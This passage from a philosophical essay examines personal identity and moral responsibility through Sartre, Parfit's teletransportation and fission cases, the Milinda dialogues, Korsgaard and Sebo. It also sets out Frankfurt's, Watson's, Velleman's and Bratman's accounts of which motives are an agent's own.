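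Sartre also objects that the unconscious gives people an excuse. Someone who feels an urge to steal a book, and learns from an analyst that it comes from a buried wish for punishment, can regard that wish as he would a stranger's. Sartre calls the result "a lie without a liar". In a related criticism, Carveth argues in *What Does Psychoanalysis Have to Learn From Existentialism?* that psychoanalysts tacitly understand that the mind involves choice and responsibility but officially refuse to acknowledge it. Freud did not accept the excuse, as his note on dreams shows. But talk of a horse and rider makes it tempting, because people don't blame a rider in the same way when the horse bolts.

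The excuse would be reasonable if the unconscious only caused what people do. A drug in the man's wine would probably have made him as sharp with the waiter as with his friend, but his hidden resolve was about the friend and presumably guided him towards remarks that would end the friendship. It worked much as a conscious decision would have, so there is good reason to count it as part of him, even if Sartre is wrong that he must have been aware of it. (It is less clear whether an implicit bias is part of a person, since it can distort a judgment without serving any aim.) The man also came to the table wanting to make peace, and counting the resolve as part of him does not make it his real self or that wish a pretence.

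## Parfit on the person as a causal series (from 1971)

Butler and Reid held that a person can be responsible for a past act only if he is strictly the same being who did it. Parfit (1984) rejected this in *Reasons and Persons*, having begun to do so in a 1971 article. He thought a person's existence consists only of a brain and body and a series of mental and physical events that cause one another in certain ways, with no further owner of those events. A choice can then belong to a person only by being part of that series, and it is not obvious how one part could be to blame for what an earlier part did.

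### Lamps, mangoes and republics

The idea is much older than Parfit. In an ancient Buddhist dialogue, the Greek king Milinda asks the monk Nāgasena whether someone who is reborn is the same person or a different one. Mendis, in *The Questions of King Milinda*, translates the reply as "Neither the same nor another". The king supposes that he is a different person from the baby he once was. Nāgasena replies that, in that case, the king never had a mother, and a criminal whose hands and feet are cut off as punishment is not the person who committed the crime. He compares a life to a lamp that burns all night. The flame before dawn is not the same as the evening flame, but only one lamp has been lit. Each state of the flame leads to the next without a break, and so do the states of a body and mind.

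The king objects that if a new body and mind are reborn, the man should be free of his evil deeds. Nāgasena describes a thief who pleads that the mangoes he took are not the ones the owner planted. The king would convict him anyway, because the stolen fruit came from the planted fruit. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Similes and Short Parables from the Questions of Milinda* also includes the story of a man who eats by lamplight in an attic, sets the thatch alight and burns down a village. He says the flame he ate by and the fire that burned the village were different fires.

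These excuses are bad, but the stories don't quite make Nāgasena's case, because the fruit and the fire change while the defendant stays the same, whereas in rebirth the defendant changes. The stories do show that a claim can outlast every part of the thing it was about, so perhaps guilt can outlast every part of the guilty person. But coming from a man's deeds isn't enough to make something share his guilt, since the ashes of the village came from his deeds too and aren't guilty.

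Hume, who took a person to be a bundle of perceptions, compared the soul to a republic, and Parfit similarly compares a person to a nation. France exists, but its existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Nobody thinks there must also be some further thing, the real France, which explains why the country of 1700 and the country of today are the same. Hume's arguments made him deeply gloomy until he recovered over dinner and backgammon, but Parfit found the same sort of conclusion a relief. He wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind.

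### Connectedness and continuity

Reductionism about persons is the view that someone's being the same person over time just consists in more particular facts about bodies, mental states and how they cause one another. Parfit adds that we can state these facts without assuming that the person is the same. He doesn't deny that people exist. (He did claim in 1984 that a complete description of reality could leave out the fact that they do, but Parfit, in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, later called this a mistake.)

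He explains what follows from the view with the example of a club whose members stop meeting. Some years later, a few of them start again with the same name and rules. Is it the old club or a new one exactly like it? If the rules don't cover this, there may be no answer. But anyone who knows who met, when, and under what rules knows everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question "empty", and he thinks that in some imaginary cases "Will that person be me?" would be empty too. Someone who believes in souls can't say this, because a soul is either present or absent.

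Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief or desire. It comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many links over a day as hold over every day in nearly everybody's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit (1973) had already defined continuity so that it has no degrees. By his psychological criterion, a woman today is the same person as a girl in the past if she is psychologically continuous with the girl, this continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the girl.

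Psychological continuity and connectedness can differ greatly over an ordinary life. Suppose that a woman of twenty has 1,600 memories, beliefs, intentions and traits, and that her direct connections to that age halve every ten years, so that the share remaining after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/10). She has 800 at thirty, 400 at forty, 200 at fifty and 100 at sixty. Each day she loses only about one in 5,300 of those that remain, which at first means one every three days or so. Each day is therefore strongly connected to the next, and the chain never breaks. At sixty she is as continuous with herself at twenty as with herself last week, although much less connected.

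Real lives don't follow the formula, because people forget most lunches within days but keep their first language until they die. Counting links also gives losing a religion the same weight as losing a memory about a shirt. But the sum shows why it matters which relation we choose, since Reid's general is continuous with the boy who robbed the orchard but only loosely connected to him.

Parfit thinks both relations matter. To show that continuity isn't enough, he imagines learning that in two days he will remember nothing of his life except tomorrow. The chain of memories would be unbroken, but most people would be horrified.

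### Teletransportation and division

In Parfit's best-known story, a traveller enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. The record travels by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exact copy of him from new matter, including the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. The man on Mars remembers pressing the button. Some people think the traveller has reached Mars, while others think he has died and somebody just like him has taken his place.

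Years later he uses a new scanner, which leaves his body intact but damages his heart. He has a few days to live and can talk to his replica over a video link. The replica promises to love his wife, look after their children and finish his book. They are clearly two people, since if one pinches himself the other feels nothing. Parfit still thinks that having such a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. He also says that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a replica. He admits he might be afraid to press the button, but compares this to his fear at the top of a skyscraper when he knows he is in no danger.

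His main argument that identity is not what matters uses a case of fission, in which one person divides into two. Suppose a man's body is dying but his brain is healthy, and surgeons move the brain into his identical brother's body. Parfit says the man survives, as he would with a new heart. People have also survived a stroke or injury that disabled half of the brain, so the man should survive if surgeons moved half of his brain and the other half perished. Now suppose he is one of triplets, and the surgeons put half of his brain into each of his brothers' bodies. Two men wake up with his memories and character, and each believes he is the patient.

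The patient can't be identical with both, because they are two people. They might live on opposite sides of the world, and years later play tennis without recognising each other. There is no reason why he would be one of them rather than the other. The only answer left seems to be that he has died. But he would have survived if either half had perished, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"

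Parfit thinks the patient is best described as neither man, but that he has lost little or nothing as a result. His relation to each man contains everything it would have contained if the other half of his brain had perished. What he had reason to care about is therefore this relation of psychological connectedness and continuity, which Parfit calls relation R. Personal identity is R plus uniqueness, meaning that R holds between the earlier person and only one later person. The existence of the other man doesn't change what the relation contains, so Parfit thinks it can't make the difference between surviving and something as bad as death.

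Nobody can perform this operation, and Parfit expects that nobody ever will, because surgeons probably couldn't divide the lower brain without damaging it. He thinks this is only a technical obstacle, as surgeons have already divided people's streams of consciousness by cutting the nerves between the two hemispheres. His assumption about uniqueness is weaker, because being the only one often matters. He grants that the patient's wife could not give two men her undivided attention, and that it would be silly for both to write the same book. These are reasons to find division awkward, but they don't seem to be reasons to dread it as we dread death.

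Division is also a problem for anyone who ties responsibility to personal identity, as Lee does in *Personal Identity, the Temporality of Agency and Moral Responsibility*. Suppose the patient robbed a bank the week before the operation. If neither man is identical with the robber, neither can deserve punishment, and a robber could escape justice by having himself divided. It seems more sensible to hold both responsible. A believer in souls could reply that one of the two is the robber, but he couldn't tell which. He might do better to follow the philosopher W. V. Quine, whom Parfit quotes, and doubt that our words have a settled meaning in cases so far from the ones we need them for.

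### The laureate and the Russian

Parfit thinks it is reasonable to claim that if a person is only a series, no one deserves punishment for a past crime, and also reasonable to deny this. He compares the question to the dispute about whether free will is compatible with determinism, where he sees a case that neither side has a decisive argument. He is more confident that a convict deserves less punishment when he is less closely connected to himself at the time of the crime, and that the convict may deserve none if the connections are very weak.

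His example is a man of ninety, a rightful holder of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at the age of twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. If his connections had halved every ten years, he would have one in 128 left. One might protest that it was just as much his crime. Parfit agrees, but thinks that this is as trivial as saying that every accomplice is just as much an accomplice. Some accomplices are still more deeply involved than others. He suggests that many countries limit the time for prosecuting crimes partly for this reason. (They have other reasons too, since witnesses die and evidence gets lost.)

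The laureate has several things in his favour besides weak connections, which may be why it is easy to feel lenient towards him. Suppose instead that a student priest injured a policeman at twenty and by ninety has become a contented extortionist. He may have lost just as many of his early memories, beliefs and aims as the laureate, but few people would think he deserves any less punishment for the assault because of it. The laureate seems to benefit from having changed for the better and owned up, and the number of lost connections doesn't measure either of these.

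Credit is also a problem for Parfit's claim. If the laureate did his great work at forty, then at ninety he has one thirty-second of his connections to the man who did it, yet nobody would say he deserves only that fraction of the prize.

The comparison with accomplices doesn't help much either. A getaway driver is less guilty than the man with the gun because he did something less bad. If the laureate is the person who hit the policeman, he committed the whole assault, and if an earlier self did it, his present self had no part in it, so in neither case did he commit one part in 128 of it.

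So a weaker connection between the laureate and his younger self probably changes which response is fitting more than it reduces his guilt. The assault no longer shows much about his character, and prison would be a strange way to treat a man who already condemns what he did. But if the policeman is alive and still limps, he can reasonably want an apology from the laureate in particular. If dementia had destroyed the laureate's memory and understanding, even an apology would be pointless, because he could no longer mean it. The assault would still be just as bad, and the young man just as guilty when he committed it.

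Parfit thinks that weaker connection may also reduce the obligation of a person who made a promise, but that it can have a different effect when the person who received the promise has changed. He imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that he is no longer there to release her.

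Her loyalty makes sense, but the idea of successive selves doesn't clearly support it. If the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man arranged to give away another person's land, and if he is the same man, he can change his mind. In *The Just Soul*, Sebo (2014) takes up this problem on a smaller scale. He argues that someone's day self and night self can be separate units of moral concern, even when they share a body, a psychology and a life story, and that this affects the morality of binding oneself. A woman who locks away the wine at noon would then have to consider the wishes of a separate self who will want it at nine.

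### Where one person's series ends

In the quarrel described earlier, the man's sharp remarks put his friend in a bad mood and perhaps affected the friend's opinions for years. So a causal chain runs from the man's hidden resolve to his friend's later states, just as one runs to his own. If a person is a causal series, we need a reason to say that only one of these chains is the man.

Parfit's definition requires the continuity to have the right kind of cause. He describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall just after his companion shouts something. The companion later tells him what he shouted, and some years after that the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear the shout, but this is not a real memory, because it comes from what his companion told him. The narrowest version of the psychological criterion requires the normal cause, which involves the continued existence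 of the brain. This rules out the climber's false memory and keeps the man separate from his friend. It also means that the traveller never reaches Mars.

Parfit thinks relation R is what matters, whatever causes it. He argues by analogy that if artificial eyes gave a blind woman experiences just like those of normal sight, they would be as good as normal sight. Similarly, a patient cured by a treatment that rarely works is as well as if it always worked. But if any cause will do, it is hard to see why being told would not. The teletransporter's signal is itself a message sent by radio, and it is unclear why it could carry a person to Mars when a very long letter could not.

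Part of the answer is that a conversation passes on only a few beliefs and feelings, far fewer than the links that connect a man with himself the next day. The scanner also copies mental states whole, whereas a listener has to understand what he hears and may not believe it. These differences are enough to separate the man from his friend. They would not give a sharp line if people could copy large parts of one mind into another, but Parfit doesn't expect one. Someone who wants a sharp line might define the right kind of cause as one that operates within a single person, but that would bring back Butler's circle.

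The cause seems to matter for guilt in a way that it doesn't for survival. Suppose a hypnotist robs a shop and then copies his vivid memory of the robbery into an honest customer's mind. The customer may feel terrible, but he is innocent, even though the robbery did cause his memory. If the hypnotist instead made a complete replica of himself, with all his plans and the knowledge of where he had hidden the money, we would be less sure that the replica was innocent. It is reasonable to require "the right kind of cause", but that requirement doesn't tell us how much of the robber's psychology someone in a new body must inherit to be guilty of the robbery.

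Parfit's definition doesn't require a connection to be conscious. The man's resolve to end the friendship was an intention, and his remarks carried it out, so the two are linked whether or not he knew it. Locke would have excluded the resolve from the person, but Parfit can include it. He can also include the wish to make peace, so being in the series doesn't settle whether the choice should be attributed to the resolve or the wish.

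### One body and a life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard starts from the need to act. She is willing to suppose, with Parfit, that no deep fact makes someone the same subject of experience over time, but she thinks people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agents. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, neither would get anything done. Because you have only one body to act with, you have to settle such conflicts. When you deliberate, you also think of yourself as choosing between your desires, not as waiting to see which is strongest. This means you identify with some principle or way of choosing.

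The same goes for unity over time. Careers, friendships and even looking after one's health take years, so a momentary agent cannot pursue them. Korsgaard reverses the usual explanation that people lead one life because they are one person. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She also rejects the idea that a present self comes first, with its own interests, and must then decide whether to cooperate with later selves, because even a trivial choice commits the chooser to some stretch of the future.

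She expects Parfit to reply that this makes personal identity shallow, since groups of people can act together too. She agrees that groups can be agents, but says that a practical necessity can be overwhelming without being deep. Parfit compares a person to a nation, but she prefers to compare a person to a state, because a nation is a people with a shared history, while a state has a constitution and a procedure for making decisions. People who live in the same territory badly need to form a state, and unity is even more necessary for the psychological functions that share a body.

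A better answer on Parfit's behalf uses Korsgaard's example of imaginary people whose bodies are replaced with copies every year after they turn thirty. She accepts that each of them would be a single person, because they could still carry out plans and keep up relationships. If so, having the same body matters only because it is how we now manage to do these things. This is close to the view that *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* attributes to Parfit, that physical relations matter only as far as mental events need a physical medium. Long plans are possible mostly because of the memories and intentions that go into relation R.

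Sharing a body may also produce less unity than Korsgaard suggests. The man in the quarrel had one mouth, and he used it both to argue about a small difference and to end a friendship. He could speak without settling the conflict between his aims.

Her comparison with a state is still useful, because ethics often requires us to treat people as definite units even if there is no metaphysical basis for doing so. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, argues that the ethical theories Parfit himself later defended seem to rely on a determinate notion of personal identity. One of these is contractualism, which judges moral principles by whether people could reasonably reject them. A Parfitian could borrow Korsgaard's answer and draw the boundaries of persons for practical purposes, as people do with states. That would probably work for ordinary lives, but it would be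 less help in deciding how many votes to give a man who had divided.

Korsgaard's argument is also mainly about the future. A woman needs her later selves to finish what she starts, but it doesn't follow that she did what her earlier selves did. If she keeps the salary and friends that an earlier self acquired, she can hardly refuse that self's debts, just as a new government has to honour old treaties and repay old loans. This is a reason to hold her liable, which is weaker than saying she is guilty.

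### Agents that last a few seconds

Sebo (2015), in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, applies reasons of this kind to moral responsibility. He supposes for the sake of argument that each agent lasts only a few seconds, although the person lasts for years. No agent could then be directly to blame for anything that happened last week. But people are already responsible in various ways for things they didn't do. Members of a team of assassins are complicit in the killing even if only one fires. Someone who hands a gun to an obviously violent man is partly to blame for what he foreseeably does with it. A president may owe an apology, on behalf of the country, for a war that an earlier president started.

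Sebo compares selves that last a few seconds to American presidents, who each serve four to eight years. A president who wants to achieve anything has to build on what earlier presidents did and hope that later ones won't undo the work. A self that lasts four to eight seconds depends even more on its predecessors and successors. By carrying on its predecessors' plans, it becomes complicit in them, and it usually shares their character and benefits from what they did.

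He tests the theory on three unfaithful husbands:

- One unconsciously arranges his whole life so that he might have an affair. He has one, lies about it, and would do it again.
- Another is tempted only when he goes to the bar. He has an affair there, regrets it, and hides it from his wife.
- The last discovers this side of himself on his only trip to Las Vegas. He goes home, confesses, and makes sure that it can't happen again.

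The first husband's present self is complicit in the affair. The second's normal self is complicit only in the cover-up, though he is partly to blame for the affair because he could have foreseen it. The third's normal self took no part in either and could not have foreseen the affair, but his wife can still criticise him for his character and hold him liable. Sebo thinks this fits our judgment that the first man is more responsible than the second, and the second more than the third, though none of them can just say that someone else did it.

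This is a more precise way to treat the laureate's case than counting his connections. If he kept the assault secret for seventy years, then many of his later selves helped to hide it, however peaceful they had become. It also fits the case of the man in the quarrel. Sebo holds that agents can share an intention without being aware of it, if that intention best explains what they do. So each brief self at the table could have been complicit in ending the friendship, even though none of them knew about the plan.

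But the theory stretches the idea of responsibility. Sebo counts people as liable when others may justifiably harm them as a side effect of punishing the guilty, as when a mother's divorce hurts her children. He admits that this isn't what we normally call responsibility. If the theory explains why a wife may leave her husband, it does so by treating his present self as a bystander.

Criticising someone for his character raises a similar problem. Sebo imagines identical twins who both drive home drunk, one of whom kills a child. Their family can criticise the other twin too, because he would have done the same. If the husband in Las Vegas had a twin with exactly the same weaknesses who stayed at home, the wife might think badly of the twin and refuse to lend him money, but he would not have betrayed her. She is angry with her husband when he comes home because he did betray her, yet if his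 present self lasts only a few seconds, Sebo's theory implies that he didn't.

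## Frankfurt, Watson and Velleman on which motives are the agent's own (from 1971)

The man in the quarrel had both a resolve to end the friendship and a wish to mend it, and Parfit's causal series contains both. If only one of them was his own choice, something must make it more his than the other when he acts, whoever he may be twenty years later. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt thought that people, unlike other animals, have wishes about their own wishes, and that a motive is more truly someone's own if he wants it to move him.

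### Wanting to want

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a peach, and a second-order desire is a desire about a desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to crave the drug, but he may have no wish to take it, and may even arrange things so that he can't. Someone else might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one he acts on, rather than his other desires. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a *second-order volition*. By forming one, a person *identifies* with a first-order desire, which makes it more truly his own, and withdraws from its rivals.

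Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and can't resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it, but always fails. The craving is his in the ordinary sense, but he has identified with his desire to abstain, so he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" drives him to the drug.

The wanton addict has the same craving, and perhaps the same aversion to it, but he doesn't care which one moves him to act. He may reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the desires that move him. According to Frankfurt, all nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes act as wantons do.

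The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to renew the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it. His craving moves him partly because of his physiology and partly because he wants it to, and wanting this is enough to make the craving his own. So a person can own an action even if he couldn't have done anything else. Repetti (2010), in *The Counterfactual Theory of Free Will*, calls such accounts "mesh" theories, because they require a fit between the will someone has and the will he wants. The fit could exist even if determinism were true.

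Frankfurt allows that people can have desires they are unaware of or sincerely deny, so the man in the quarrel could have wanted to break with his friend without knowing it. If he also wanted to act on his wish for peace, his resentment moved him somewhat as the craving moves the unwilling addict, though unlike the addict he did not recognize the desire or resist it. Frankfurt adds that people can also deceive themselves about their second-order desires, so the man may have wanted, without knowing it, to act on his resentment.

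### Watson's objection and his alternative

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objects that a second-order volition is only another desire, so to add it to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose a woman wants a slice of cake, wants to refuse it, and wants her desire to refuse it to win. She now has two desires on one side and one on the other, but it isn't clear why the desire about a desire should represent where she stands. She may not care about it, or may find it tiresome and put it down to her mother's nagging. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need the support of a fourth-order one.

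Watson instead uses an agent's values to determine which motives are her own. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any good in the act, not even good that is outweighed by the good of refraining. Watson also contrasts a celibate who considers giving up sex a real loss, but does so for something better, with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and that he loses nothing by resisting them. Both have sexual desires, but only the celibate places any value on satisfying them.

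A person's *valuational system*, in Watson's terms, is the set of considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, leads him to judge what is best, all things considered. His *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move him to act. He acts freely to the extent that he can act on his values, and unfreely when some other motive prevents this. Watson thinks that people usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should move them. If a woman judges that she ought to visit her uncle in hospital, she will also want to act on her desire to go rather than her desire to stay at home. But this second-order volition comes from her judgment about the visit, and the judgment doesn't get its authority from the volition.

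Watson gives values this authority because a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. This makes values a better place to stop than higher-order desires, but it shows only that she can't disown all her values together. She may still disown a particular one, for example if she judges idleness wicked and wishes she didn't.

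Watson excludes some attitudes of this kind. Someone raised to think divorce wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it after she no longer sees any reason to stay married. Her aversion then comes from her upbringing and isn't one of her values, which are the principles and ends she would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". That seems right if she has made up her mind about divorce, but it doesn't help much if she alternates between thinking divorce wicked and thinking it sensible, and is equally cool each time.

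### Decisive commitment and satisfaction

Frankfurt saw the threat of a regress of higher-order desires in 1971. He replied that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work can refuse to consider whether he wants to want this. Watson calls this reply arbitrary because Frankfurt rules out the next question without answering it. He adds that if commitment is what matters, people could commit themselves directly to courses of action, and higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

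Frankfurt answered the charge of arbitrariness in 1987 by comparing reflection on one's desires to checking arithmetic. A man who has added up some figures can check his answer, then check the check, and so on forever. Stopping is arbitrary if he does it because he is bored, but not if he does it because he is confident that further checks would give the same result. Similarly, someone can commit himself to a desire because he is confident that more reflection would not change his mind.

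This is a good reason to stop reflecting, but the sum has a right answer whoever does it. There is no such answer about which desire to identify with unless one course of action is more worth taking than another, and then the explanation depends on the person's values, as Watson's does. Committing oneself is also something a person does, so it can't explain what makes any event in a person his own doing.

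In 1992 Frankfurt explained identification in terms of *satisfaction* instead of commitment. A person identifies with a desire if he has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is the absence of any tendency to change his condition, not a further desire or decision. A man who is comfortable in his chair has no urge to get up, and he doesn't need to approve of having no urge. Satisfaction stops the regress because it adds nothing that would itself need support.

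Being satisfied with a desire doesn't show that the desire is a person's own, though. An addict who has tried and failed to quit for twenty years may come to want his craving to move him to act, just to end the struggle, and be too tired to want anything else. Frankfurt required satisfaction to come from a person's understanding of his own condition and not from inattention, which rules out people who have never thought about their motives. But the exhausted addict has thought about little else and may understand his condition very well.

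### The disappearing agent

The trouble with commitment also affects the standard theory of action. On this theory, when a woman opens a window to get some fresh air, her desire and belief cause an intention, which causes her arm to move, but she herself seems to play no part. *Agency and Alienation* quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that, if the world is pictured as only events and their causes, everything anyone does is "part of a larger course of events" that nobody does. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* describes the worry that the agent is merely an "arena" for events.

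Roderick Chisholm's solution was to make the agent herself a cause. When she moves her hand, she causes some event in her brain, and no earlier event causes her to do so. Frankfurt replied that Chisholm gives no reason to think a rabbit moving its leg is less likely to perform this miracle than a person moving her hand. He also saw no reason to want to perform it, since nothing Chisholm says suggests that it would feel different from moving one's hand in the ordinary way.

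Velleman tries to explain the agent's role in action without appealing to a miracle. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he says that when someone acts in the full sense, her reasons influence her to form an intention, which she then carries out; they don't produce the intention by themselves. Something in her must therefore respond to the reasons by forming the intention, and then to the intention by moving her limbs. Velleman proposes that whatever does this is the agent, as far as action is concerned. He compares this to the way a person digests her dinner, although only some parts of her do the digesting.

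Velleman needs a motive that the agent can't stand back from and criticise, because the agent is always the one doing the criticising. His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. She can ask whether to give in to her ambition, her anger or her pity. But if she asks whether she has good reason to be moved by reasons, that same desire is already moving her to ask. She could get rid of it only if she stopped thinking about what to do. So it doesn't need backing from a further motive, and the regress doesn't start.

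This desire takes effect by adding its strength to other motives. Suppose we could measure desires, and a woman's desire to go swimming had a strength of 5 and her desire to finish a difficult letter a strength of 4. If only these desires counted, she would go swimming. But she judges that she has better reason to finish the letter, and her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds 2 to that side, bringing it to 6, so she finishes the letter. If it had added only a half, she would have gone swimming against her better judgment. Velleman thinks that when we say she threw her weight behind finishing the letter, we are describing what this desire did.

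Velleman thinks that the motives in the quarrel worked as motives ordinarily do, but that the man himself neither formed the decision to end the friendship nor helped carry it out. The man could therefore say that his resentment was speaking, not he. Velleman's account explains how the decision could be alien to the man even though he never struggled against it, which Frankfurt's account didn't explain.

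Velleman's conclusion is much more plausible about the man's decision to end the friendship than about his remarks. He never considered whether to end the friendship, but each of his retorts may have seemed to him a fair answer to what his friend had just said. If so, his desire to act in accordance with reasons was at work as he spoke, even though his resentment affected what struck him as fair. Velleman later gave more importance to an agent's sense of what it makes sense for him to do. This leads to a similar result, because the remarks made sense to the man as answers but not as steps towards ending the friendship.

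Hornsby thinks the problem of the disappearing agent comes from the way philosophers redescribe actions. They start with the true claim that the woman opened the window because she wanted air. Then they treat her wanting as an item inside her that acts as a cause, and reduce her action to a movement of her arm. But the action was *her opening the window*, so anyone who has picked it out has already found the agent. This is a good answer about the window, but it helps less with the quarrel, because we know which human being was speaking and still want to know whether he decided to end the friendship.

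### Bratman's plans and policies

The desire to act in accordance with reasons might be the same in a miser and a saint, so Velleman's account of the agent leaves out nearly everything that makes a person who he is. This need not be a problem for his account, because in *Self to Self* Velleman (2020) denies that a single "self" both governs our actions and makes us the same people over time.

Michael Bratman, by contrast, connects acting for oneself with lasting over time. His theory begins with plans, which he thinks are more than combinations of desires and beliefs. Suppose a woman wants to move to Lisbon and also wants to stay near her sister. She may go on wanting both for years. But once she decides to move, she gives notice on her flat, starts learning Portuguese and stops applying for jobs nearby. She doesn't reopen the question every morning, even if she misses her sister as much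 as she expected. Her decision settles what her desires had left open, and her later choices can build on it.

A policy is a more general plan, and some policies are about which desires to treat as reasons. The same woman might have a policy of giving her wish for revenge no weight when she decides how to treat her relatives. She would still feel the wish, but she wouldn't count it as a reason to leave her brother out of her will.

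Bratman thinks such policies speak for her because they organise her thought and action over many years, partly through the connections that Locke's successors use to explain identity over time. An intention she forms in March and carries out in October is one of Parfit's psychological connections, and a policy she keeps for twenty years supplies many more. So the motives with authority to speak for her also help to make her a single continuing agent. Korsgaard also held that people have to unify themselves in order to act, but Bratman thinks particular plans and policies unify them. To stop the regress, he borrows from Frankfurt and requires the woman to be satisfied with a policy, in the sense that it doesn't conflict with her other policies about what to treat as a reason.

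But a policy can organise someone's life without being truly her own. A wife may have a policy of deferring to her husband that has shaped her friendships, savings and daily life for forty years. If she ignores it one afternoon and buys a piano, she may be acting more for herself than she has in all that time. Bratman can reply that this policy conflicts with others she has, but in some sad cases there might be no such conflict.

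On Bratman's account, the man's resolve to end the friendship might not count as his own if he had a policy of not letting small grievances affect how he treated old friends. But suppose the resolve had been at work for two years, leading him to turn down his friend's invitations and forget his birthday. It would then have organised much of his conduct. Bratman could answer that it never guided what the man treated as a reason when he thought about what to do. If that is why the resolve wasn't his, Bratman rules it out for much the same reason as Velleman, and how long it lasted makes no difference.

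### Acting better than one's values

Frankfurt mentions people who are moved by kindness when they intend to be nasty. He treats them like people who are moved by nastiness when they want to be kind, since both go against their higher-order desires. Suppose a bailiff believes that pity is a weakness and that debtors deserve what they get. He goes to a flat to take away a table, finds a boy doing his homework on it, and leaves, telling his office that nobody was in. He is ashamed of himself all the way home. He wanted to be moved by his sense of duty, and hardness is what he values. On Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts, his kindness therefore seems no more his own than the craving is the unwilling addict's. Most of us would still think better of him for it. (Philosophers often use Huckleberry Finn, who helps a runaway slave while believing it is wrong, to make the same point.)

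Watson might reply that the bailiff values kindness more than he admits. Watson says that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, we would have reason to deny that he held it, so what people do is some evidence of what they value. But the bailiff has taken many tables, and one exception doesn't show that he values kindness. In a cool moment he might sincerely call it a lapse.

A more promising reply is that these accounts are about self-government, not moral credit. The bailiff can deserve credit for what he did even though he failed to govern himself by his own principles. This reply is harder for Frankfurt to use. He says that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he did it of his own free will, and he thinks the unwilling addict can truly say that he doesn't take the drug of his own free will. Frankfurt could add that the bailiff, unlike the addict, might have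 resisted his desire. The difference between them would then depend on what each could have resisted rather than on what each identified with. Watson admits in a footnote that his own distinction between valuing and desiring doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion.

Velleman's account isn't much better. The bailiff thought he had most reason to take the table, so his pity overcame his desire to act in accordance with reasons. On Velleman's account, this means that his pity caused him to leave the table behind, but he didn't act. Yet the boy's homework was a good reason to leave it, and in feeling pity the bailiff responded to that reason, even though he didn't believe it was one.

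Watson conceded in 1987 that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't think best. A man may enjoy playing cards until three in the morning while thinking that he should have gone to bed at eleven. He acts against his values, but he doesn't feel at odds with himself, and his motive isn't alien to him.

### Manufactured endorsement

Watson's other worry, in his introduction to *Free Will*, concerns the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like the lives it has assigned them. They may have the will they want to have. Watson adds in a note that the objection applies equally to his own theory, presumably because conditioning can give people values as well as second-order desires. It could also give them the policies Bratman describes. A desire to act in accordance with reasons does little to protect people if someone else has decided what will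 seem to them to be a reason. Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, argues that Frankfurt's identification is not enough to make someone directly responsible for an action, that is, responsible in a way that doesn't depend on something he did earlier.

Frankfurt replies that manipulation need not remove responsibility. Suppose somebody deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Frankfurt says that the addict and the person who addicted him may both be fully responsible for his taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares this to a light with two switches, either of which can turn it on. If two people flick the switches at the same moment, neither knowing about the other, each is fully responsible for the light's going on.

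The comparison works if the manipulator produced only the craving and the addict's delight in it is his own. If the manipulator also produced the delight, it is more like one person flicking both switches. In later replies to his critics, Frankfurt accepted that a person can be responsible in something close to this harder case. He said that a manipulator who controls someone's thoughts from moment to moment makes him a puppet, but that someone who is given a new character and then left alone is responsible for what he does with it, since nobody chooses the causes that first form his character.

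Other philosophers add that an endorsement is a person's own only if it came about in a way that didn't bypass his ability to assess it. This excludes endorsements produced by hypnosis or secret drugs, but it threatens to exclude those formed in childhood as well, since a three-year-old can't assess what her parents teach her about sharing. The usual answer is that a decent upbringing leaves her able to question these lessons later, whereas conditioning tries to prevent that. This is a real difference, although some upbringings come close to conditioning.

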